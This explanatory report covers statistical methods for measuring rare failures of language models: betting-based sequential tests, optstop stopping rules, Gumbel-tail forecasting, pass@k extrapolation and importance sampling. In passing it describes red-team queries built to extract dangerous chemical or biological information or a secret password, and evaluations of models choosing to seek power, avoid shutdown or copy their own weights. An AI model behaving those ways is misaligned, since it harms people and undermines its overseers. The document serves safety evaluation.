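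AI testers have the same difficulty. They may stop because the money runs out, a release date moves or a result looks odd, and they can plan for few of these events. They need a guarantee that is *anytime-valid*, meaning it holds however often they inspect the results and whenever they stop.

### Testing by betting

One way to get such a guarantee is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the tester wants to reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis on every trial:

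- after a clean trial, multiply the stake by 0.999/0.99
- after a failure, multiply it by 0.1
- reject the hypothesis if the stake ever reaches 20

These are the same multipliers as in Wald's example. Without a failure, the stake grows by 0.9% per trial and reaches 20 at trial 332. One failure before then cuts the stake to a tenth of its value, and the tester needs 587 trials in all to reach 20.

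The bets are fair if the true rate is exactly 1%. On average, one trial then multiplies the stake by

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

If the rate is higher than 1%, failures come more often and the tester loses money on average. Either way, someone who tests an unacceptable model can't expect to make a profit.

*Ville's inequality* turns this into an error rate. It states that a stake that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A gambler who quits on reaching 20, and otherwise plays until a fixed closing time, leaves with at most 1 on average, because no choice of when to quit can make a fair or losing game profitable. If the gambler reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would bring the average above 1. This holds for any closing time, however late, so the limit covers the whole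 run. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial and stop for any reason without raising the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis above 5%.

This freedom costs some extra trials. The table compares the bet with the fixed plans above.

| Failures seen | Trials needed with the bet | Trials needed with a plan fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 299 |
| 1 | 587 | 473 |
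| 2 | 842 | 628 |
| 3 | 1,098 | 773 |

A tester with a fixed plan must choose one line of the right-hand column before starting. With the bet, the tester can start without knowing how many failures will occur, and can keep testing after one.

An ordinary clean test is also a bet of this kind, with the whole stake risked on every trial. Each clean trial multiplies the stake by 1/0.99, so a stake of 1 reaches 20 after the 299 trials of the fixed plan. A single failure loses everything, and rerunning the test means putting in a new stake. A tester who has put in five stakes of 1 and ends with 20 has only quadrupled the total, which limits the error to 25%, not 5%. To keep the limit at 5%, the tester would have to divide one stake into five parts and grow one of them a hundredfold, which takes 459 clean trials.

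The size of the bets affects how soon the test ends but not its validity. These bets suit a model with a failure rate near 0.1%. If the true rate is above about 0.4%, the stake tends to shrink, and the test will probably never reject a 1% failure rate, even if the model meets the requirement. For a model with a rate of 0.5%, better multipliers would be 0.995/0.99 after a pass and 0.5 after a failure, and the test would then take about 1,900 trials on average. The tester may change the bets during the test, as long as each bet is set before the trial it applies to.

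### Confidence sequences for language models

Statisticians call a running stake like this an *e-process*. A tester can run one against every possible failure rate at once and keep the rates whose stakes have never reached 20. The remaining rates form a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that guarantee only at a sample size fixed in advance. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces confidence sequences to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967.

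*CELEUS* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmarks with a very large pool of questions. A small language model first estimates where the tested model will go wrong. The method then samples the questions that look informative more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. It stops when the interval for the error rate is 5 percentage points wide.

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Standard e-process | Same, with improved use of the pool | CELEUS |
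|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The last three columns give the median number of questions tested. CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer questions than the standard method, but the fourth column shows that much of this reduction is possible without a small model or a guided choice of questions.

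The paper also tests an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which regroups the questions based on the results as they come in. On simulated data, Cer-Eval's 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results on a benchmark to predict which questions a new model would get right. They compared several ways of choosing the next question from a set of 500, with target widths from 5 to 15 percentage points. No method was best throughout, and choosing uniformly at random sometimes beat more elaborate methods. If a method makes some questions very unlikely to be chosen, choosing one of them requires a large correction for uneven selection, so the tester has to bet cautiously on every question. CELEUS limits this problem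 by giving each remaining question at least 40% of its chance under uniform selection, which may help explain why guided choice did better there. Hsu and Shekhar call their paper preliminary, and its experiments use synthetic benchmarks.

Separate guarantees for each category of question require even more trials. Hait shows that, in a simplified case with equal categories, combining separate confidence sequences for J categories instead of pooling the data makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide. With 16 categories, a tester would need roughly 16 times as many trials for the same precision. Testers can avoid unnecessary trials by deciding beforehand whether the report needs a valid interval for each category or only for the total.

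These target widths are all too wide to detect a failure that occurs once in 500 trials. An interval from 0% to 5% contains that rate and rates 20 times higher. CELEUS also adds a margin because its question pool is only a sample of possible questions. On SST-2, this margin alone is 0.57 percentage points on each side, even after testing the entire pool. The simple bet against a stated rate works better for rare failures.

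### AISI's optstop

AISI has released a software package, optstop, that decides when to end an evaluation. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how it works. It calculates a *credible interval*, a Bayesian range that contains the score with a stated probability given the prior and the data. Testing stops when

upper end − lower end < δ

By default, the interval has a 97% probability of containing the score. In Pilditch's experiments, δ is 0.05, so the score is known to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The package uses one such rule to decide when to stop repeating each question and another for the whole task. A fallback rule stops testing if the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

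The main experiment covered nine combinations of task and scoring method, most with 2,000 trials (200 questions asked ten times each). Pilditch ran all the trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, with scores that differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. With pass/fail scoring, the kind most relevant to failure rates, the savings were 59% to 84%. These are large savings for a team that wants to know whether a model scores 50% or 60%.

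A width rule can stop testing too early to catch rare events. A score close to 0% or 100% varies little from trial to trial, so the interval narrows fastest where a few unusual trials matter most. In a simple version of the rule, where all trials share one failure rate and the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the interval is narrower than 0.05 after 68 trials without a failure. A model that fails once in 500 trials has an 87% chance of passing all 68. Stopping there would be close to stopping after the 100-query test at the start of this section.

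The package has a safeguard for low scores. When the estimated score is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by 5 before comparing it with δ. The interval must then be narrower than 0.01, which takes 348 trials without a failure in the simple version. A model that fails on average once in 500 trials would still pass all 348 about half the time.

The main experiment never triggered this safeguard, because its lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a stated true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times too high. With the factor of 5, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials but added little accuracy.

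For this check, however, Pilditch raised the safeguard's activation threshold from the default 1% to 10%. The unprotected run stopped with an estimate of 2.7%, so at the default threshold the safeguard would probably have stayed off and the run would still have ended at 120 trials. The check shows that the factor of 5 works once active, but gives little assurance that it will activate in time.

The safeguard also protects only against missing rare successes. Pilditch argues that one success in a hundred attempts reveals an ability, while one failure in a hundred matters less when the model can clearly do the task. That is sensible when testing whether a model can write an exploit, but a safety test needs to find rare failures, and the safeguard would add no extra caution for a score of 99.8% safe. A tester could get round this by scoring the unwanted behaviour as the "success". Even then,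 the pass/fail model for a whole task can't represent a rate below 0.25% on any question, which excludes one failure in 500 (0.2%). A smaller δ would delay stopping but wouldn't remove that limit.

Finally, a narrow interval can miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability of containing the true value did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch acknowledges that optstop guarantees the interval's width but not how often it contains the true value.

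### The dispute over stopping rules

Pilditch defends stopping based on an interval's width with an argument that Bayesian statisticians have made for decades. The *posterior*, the distribution of belief about the rate after seeing the data, depends only on the prior and on how probable each rate makes the data, so the tester's reason for stopping doesn't affect it.

For example, suppose a test records three failures in 1,000 trials, and the last trial is one of the failures. One tester planned 1,000 trials from the start, and another planned to stop at the third failure. For both, the probability of the results at a failure rate p is proportional to

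p³ × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁷

With the same prior, the two testers reach the same posterior. But their conventional 95% upper limits differ, at 0.77% for the first tester and 0.63% for the second, because a conventional limit depends on what other results the plan could have produced. To a Bayesian, it seems absurd that identical results should mean different things because the testers had different intentions.

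Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Armitage's book of the same name, called sequential analysis "a hoax". He objected to Armitage's making control of the two error probabilities a primary requirement, and thought experimenters should feel free to change their stopping rule halfway through. Armitage had replied that he doubted whether science would gain from asking researchers to put numbers on their vague prior beliefs. He also thought that trials as large as Anscombe's theory implied were beyond the resources of the time.

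The other side's main reply concerns long-run error rates, which do depend on the stopping rule. A tester who checks an unbiased model after every choice will wrongly call it biased more often than one who checks once, and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior does not prevent this. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior. If the true rates of many models were spread out as the prior assumes, 95% intervals would contain 95% of them under any stopping rule. For one particular rate, such as exactly 50% or one in 500, the intervals may contain the true rate much less often.

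The choice of prior therefore matters a lot in optstop. Its default for pass/fail tasks places about 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%. That is reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, but a safety test for rare failures measures rates that this prior treats as very unlikely. Pilditch also notes that the Bayesian argument doesn't strictly cover stopping individual questions, because the prior there is itself adjusted to the data.

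The Bayesian argument doesn't justify stopping at the first pass. After 100 trials without a failure, a posterior from a flat prior still extends to a failure rate of about 3%, so it doesn't support a claim that the rate is as low as one in 500. The argument also doesn't justify rerunning a test until it passes, because the posterior has to account for all the relevant data, including the failed attempts.

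Long-run error rates seem the better standard for a published safety result, because the developer usually wants a pass and readers may not share the developer's prior. But a tester doesn't always have to choose between error rates and Bayesian reasoning. The stake in the betting example is a likelihood ratio, so a Bayesian can use it too. Someone who initially thought the rate was either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, would be 95.2% sure of the lower rate when the stake reached 20. Someone who rejects priors can rely on Ville's inequality, which caps at 5% the chance of wrongly rejecting a rate of 1% or more. Both can draw their conclusions at the same trial without knowing why the tester stopped there.

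## Can failures be forecast beyond the number of queries tested?

If a test of 1,000 different queries finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the results of a much larger test without running it. The method measures how close each tested query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolates from the queries that come closest.

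Their measure is the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour in one sample from the model. If a test asks each query once and sees no failures, a query that fails one time in fifty looks the same as one that fails one time in a million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that small elicitation probabilities are common. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

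### Three quantities to forecast

Suppose a model will receive n different queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three things about them:

- *worst-query risk*, the highest of the n elicitation probabilities
- *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%
- *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

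Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the most effective query and reuse it. Behaviour frequency counts only the queries that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the same detection probability as before, but with a different failure rate for each query. All three can depend heavily on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test is likely to miss those queries.

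### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw a random set of queries of the kind the model will meet in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of all queries, the second highest the top 0.2%, and so on. This percentage is the *tail share*.
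4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their tail shares.
5. Extend the line to a tail share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries.

The score spreads out probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 10⁻⁴ has −2.22, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.6. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extending the line never produces a probability above 100%.

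The reason to expect a straight line is *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, however the individual values are distributed. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

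The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel type. The other two types have a heavier tail or a tail that ends at a fixed maximum, and either would bend the line. Jones and colleagues defend their choice by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but its fit still has to be checked on data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) suggests by its title that estimates of a tail's type are unreliable, so checking may be difficult.

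### A worked example

Suppose a tester finds that the top 1% of queries begins at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. As the tail share falls tenfold, −log p shrinks from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the scores lie on a straight line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold drop in the tail share.

| Number of queries | −log p | Forecast worst-query risk |
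|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the fraction of queries that fail more often than a given rate. About one query in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time, and one in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time.

To estimate the aggregate risk, one adds up the probabilities along the line. If the model answered a million queries once each, the top 1% of queries would cause about 1.3 failures on average, so the chance of at least one failure would be at least 73%. Yet the model would fail on the worst of those queries only about 7% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

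A change to a single query can alter the forecast a great deal. In a set of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1% is one query. If its elicitation probability had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.03%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it less sensitive to any one query, but the other 990 queries still don't affect it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

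Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They chose 19 pieces of information and had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries designed to extract each one. They then tested two Claude models from 2024 (3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku) and the base models behind them. For each forecast, they used 100 to 1,000 queries as the evaluation set and tried to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

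For most of these tests, the unwanted behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word within it. A single pass through the model gives the probability of a fixed sentence, with no sampling. This made the experiment practical, but the probability leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

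| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude in the worst-query risk is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 (geometric mean). A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

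The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. When forecasting risk over 10,000 queries in use, the method did no better than the baseline with 100 evaluation queries, but increasing these to 1,000 reduced its error from 2.15 to 1.29, while the baseline's error stayed near 2.1.

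The advantage was largest for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues forecast how often the probability of the key word would exceed thresholds from 10% to 90%. They made forecasts only when queries above the threshold were too rare to expect in the evaluation set. The baseline was wrong by a factor of several thousand, because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in the estimated frequency of queries above a threshold.

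The aggregate-risk forecasts extended to 500,000 queries. Only 100,000 queries existed for each piece of information, so the larger sets contained repeats and slightly understated the true risk.

The "misaligned choices" in the table came from two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The researchers kept the question fixed and used about 100,000 versions of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Errors in the worst-query risk were tiny, partly because a model choosing between two options often gives each a substantial probability, which leaves little room for a forecast to be wrong by powers of ten. On questions where the misaligned option's probability never exceeded 50% under any system prompt in the evaluation set, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers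 averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted how many answers contained the key word anywhere. From evaluation sets of up to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst-query risk in sets of up to 10,000 with an average error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in the evaluation set but above 50% in the larger set, the method correctly predicted the change 75% of the time.

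The forecasts can also help testers decide where to focus their effort. In another experiment, a tester could generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

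### What the experiments left untested

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. They expect the line to continue to the billions of queries that a deployed model receives, but nobody has checked it at that scale. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude, about twice the range they tested.

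The evaluation queries and the later queries also came from the same generator, so the experiments did not include any shift between test and use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that changing the source of prompts changes the probability being measured. A forecast for machine-written attacks therefore does not estimate the probability of failure on prompts that customers write.

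Elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. In the worked example, the tester would need to sample millions of responses to a single query to measure a probability of 10⁻⁶ by counting. The tester can avoid this by calculating the probability that the model produces a fixed sentence, but this works less well for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning.

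Instead of using fixed sentences, Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer by importance sampling, which needs fewer samples to study rare outputs. They used 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, measured 30% of them, and predicted how likely the highest chance among the rest was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the measured one and the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both.

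Their paraphrases also show how much the choice of queries matters. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, another open model, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%.

### Rare kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail method on a harder case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method under-predicted the worst case for all eleven open models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst case among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, even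 though the extrapolation covered less than one order of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. One is noise from having only a few high scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the top 0.1%, but on a logarithmic scale that score lies, on average, further out in the tail, so the fitted line rises too quickly. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A different formula for the tail shares would remove the average bias but not the scatter.

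Another part of the error comes from curvature. If the true tail is heavier than exponential, the scores rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low. If the tail is lighter, the forecast is too high. A more flexible curve can reduce this error.

The remaining part comes from kinds of query missing from the evaluation set, and no choice of curve can remove it. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the ordinary prompts' scores are no guide to the rare ones, they can fall exactly on a straight line and still lead to the wrong forecast.

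Forecasts also become less accurate when the mix of prompts changes. In an experiment with prompts designed to extract a password, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest type of attack and tested it on the other types. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. The training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version meant to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

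An accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise a risk score. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and tested them on the same kinds of prompt they had trained on, so the method seems most useful for known types of attack and can't be relied on for types left out of training.

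### More attempts at the same queries

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when a model receives more queries. If an attacker instead repeats the same queries many times, the tester wants to extrapolate the pass@k curve beyond the number of attempts tested.

The usual forecasting method draws a straight line through the measured part of the curve on logarithmic scales. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults with this method. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. Some curves don't follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at large k.

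For example, suppose the share of queries still unbroken after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term dominates when k is small, and the second when k is large. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.36% of queries will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The true share is 2.6%, about seven times as high.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial model, which gives each query its own success rate. They also allocate more of the samples to the hardest queries, because these determine the curve at large k. They compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 real samples per problem, and their method did at least as well as the older ones for every model, budget and value of k they tested. The benefit of focusing on hard queries was difficult to isolate in the real data, so the clearest evidence for it comes from simulations.

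Extending the curve to more samples can change which model looks safer. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which also uses a small number of attempts to predict attack success over many, reports similar reversals between attack methods.

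### The limit on what n attempts can reveal

The data may be insufficient to forecast failures, however good the fitting method is. One attempt per query can't show whether a few queries always cause failures or all of them occasionally do. OpenAI's single robustness score for GPT-5.5 has the same limitation.

A second attempt at each query would separate these two cases, but other cases would still look identical. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that if attempts are independent and the tester pools the results from all queries, n attempts per query determine the curve up to k = n. Beyond that, except in special cases, different mixtures of success rates fit the same data but give different forecasts. Adding queries makes the curve more precise up to k = n, but extending it further requires more attempts per query.

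Singh and Singh calculated how wide the remaining range is, using public results in which Llama-3 models made 10,000 attempts at each of 127 to 140 mathematics or programming problems. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the range of values for that share compatible with data from only 16 or 64 attempts per problem.

| Model and problem set | Unsolved after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
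|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts per problem, the highest compatible value for the 70B model on MATH is about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the ranges are narrow. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of problems with the same mix of difficulty, so they leave out sampling error. For a real test of 128 problems with 16 attempts each, a conservative 95% interval for the 8B model on MATH would typically run from almost zero to 42%.

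The beta-binomial model had mixed results on the same data. When fitted to 64 attempts per problem, it overestimated the unsolved share by 33% and 43% on the two MATH sets and by 6% on CodeContests. On GSM8K, it forecast 0.001% when the true figure was about 0.2%, because nearly all the remaining failures came from one unusually hard problem. If the attempts had been attacks, the overestimates would have made the AI model look safer than it was, and the GSM8K underestimate would have made it look less safe.

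Singh and Singh recommend reporting such forecasts separately from direct measurements, with the range the data allow and a check against results held back from the fit.

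## Can a rare failure be measured without drawing the full sample?

A tester can make a rare failure common during the test, then correct the estimate for that change. Unlike forecasting, which extends a measured curve towards failures that nobody has observed, this method measures failures directly. It can require far fewer trials than plain sampling, which draws trials at their natural rate and counts the failures, but if done badly, it gives a precise estimate of the failure rate that is much too low.

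### What plain sampling costs

For a rare failure, the standard error of a measured rate is about √(p/n), so the number of trials needed is

n ≈ p / (standard error)²

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ as its example. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹², or ten million trials, which would contain about 100 failures. For any rare failure with rate p, a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p trials. Seeing a failure at least once takes far fewer trials. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, 300,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing one.

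Aerospace engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

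Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They fitted a line to data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from six programs. For one program, the line reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing alone can't establish such extreme reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate trigger for that work was a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

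Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process test inputs much faster than they arrive in use. A developer can send a model millions of separate queries in parallel, so the main constraint on running ten million trials is money. But measuring a failure rate of one in a billion with the same relative precision would take 100 billion trials. Someone also has to check the answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing them.

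### How importance sampling works

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials in three steps:

1. Draw outputs from a changed distribution, Q, in which failures are common.
2. Give each output x a weight, P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is its probability under the original distribution.
3. Add up the weights of the outputs that failed, and divide by the total number of outputs drawn.

In symbols, the estimate from k outputs is

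p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If Q produces some failing output 1,000 times as often as P does, each appearance counts for only a thousandth. The two effects cancel, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose a model should keep a password secret, but one query can make it leak the password in only two ways. It writes the password normally with a probability of 2 in a million and backwards with a probability of 8 in a million, so the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵. The table shows two altered versions of the model that a tester might sample from instead.

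| Leak | Original model | Version 1 | Weight | Version 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 0.000002 | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
| Written backwards | 0.000008 | 40% | 0.00002 | 0.001% | 0.8 |

The tester draws 100 answers from version 1 and gets 49 leaks, 12 normal and 37 backwards. The estimate is 49 × 0.00002/100, or 0.98 × 10⁻⁵. Its standard error is about 10⁻⁶, so these 100 answers give as precise an estimate as ten million answers from the original model would.

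The example is idealised because it has only two failing answers, so the tester could add their probabilities. A real model can fail in far too many ways to list, but the tester can still calculate the probability of any one answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive *tokens* (words or parts of words). The saving is also unusually large in the example because both leaks have the same weight.

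Weights usually vary, and they vary more in long answers. If an altered model makes every token 5% more likely than the original does, a 200-token answer becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely. The altered model therefore has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the original.

### A confident underestimate

Version 2 in the table fails as often as version 1, but almost always by writing the password normally. A tester who draws 1,000 answers from it will see about 500 normal leaks and probably no backwards ones. The estimate is then 2 in a million, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 2.1 in a million, although the true rate is five times higher.

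This happens in 99% of such tests. In the other 1%, the sample includes a backwards leak, whose weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. Over all possible tests, the estimates average exactly to the true rate, although almost every individual estimate is wrong. Drawing 10,000 answers instead would narrow the interval further but still miss the backwards leak 90% of the time.

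If the altered model could never write the password backwards, the estimate would be too low even on average. Testers prevent this by mixing in some samples from the original model. If 10% of the samples come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10. But the missing failure would still be hard to find. In a sample of 1,000 answers, 100 would come from the original model, and the chance that any of those leaked the password backwards would be less than 0.1%.

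A larger plain sample is a better check. A sample of 400,000 answers from the original model has a 96% chance of containing at least one backwards leak. This is far more work than the weighted test, but it takes only 4% of the ten million trials needed to measure the whole rate by plain sampling.

### Sampling from an altered model

Wu and Hilton posed an earlier version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), asking how often a randomly drawn input would make a language model choose a particular token. Three papers on the programme of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, deal with whole answers.

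Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a single query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. They repeatedly sample answers to that query from an altered version of the model that is more willing to give harmful ones. An AI judge decides which answers are harmful, and they then weight the results to estimate the probability for the original model.

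They tested five open models on their 313 harmful requests. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted answers with one from 10,000 plain answers, and most pairs agreed closely. They report that their method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that rate, a plain sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing at least one failure.

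The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in tests on two of the models, with 20 harmless but leading queries for each fault. At every sample size, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as the plain ones, and their advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison becomes weak at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴, roughly where the method is most needed, because 10,000 plain answers then contain only one failure on average. A single failure gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with it is not strong evidence. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the plain sample, so a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁴ had a 37% chance of being left out.

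Below that level, the plain sample can't confirm the estimates. For one request, the paper estimates a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. That estimate may be right, but it could be far too low if the altered model rarely produced the most likely kind of harmful answer, and there would be no visible sign of the error.

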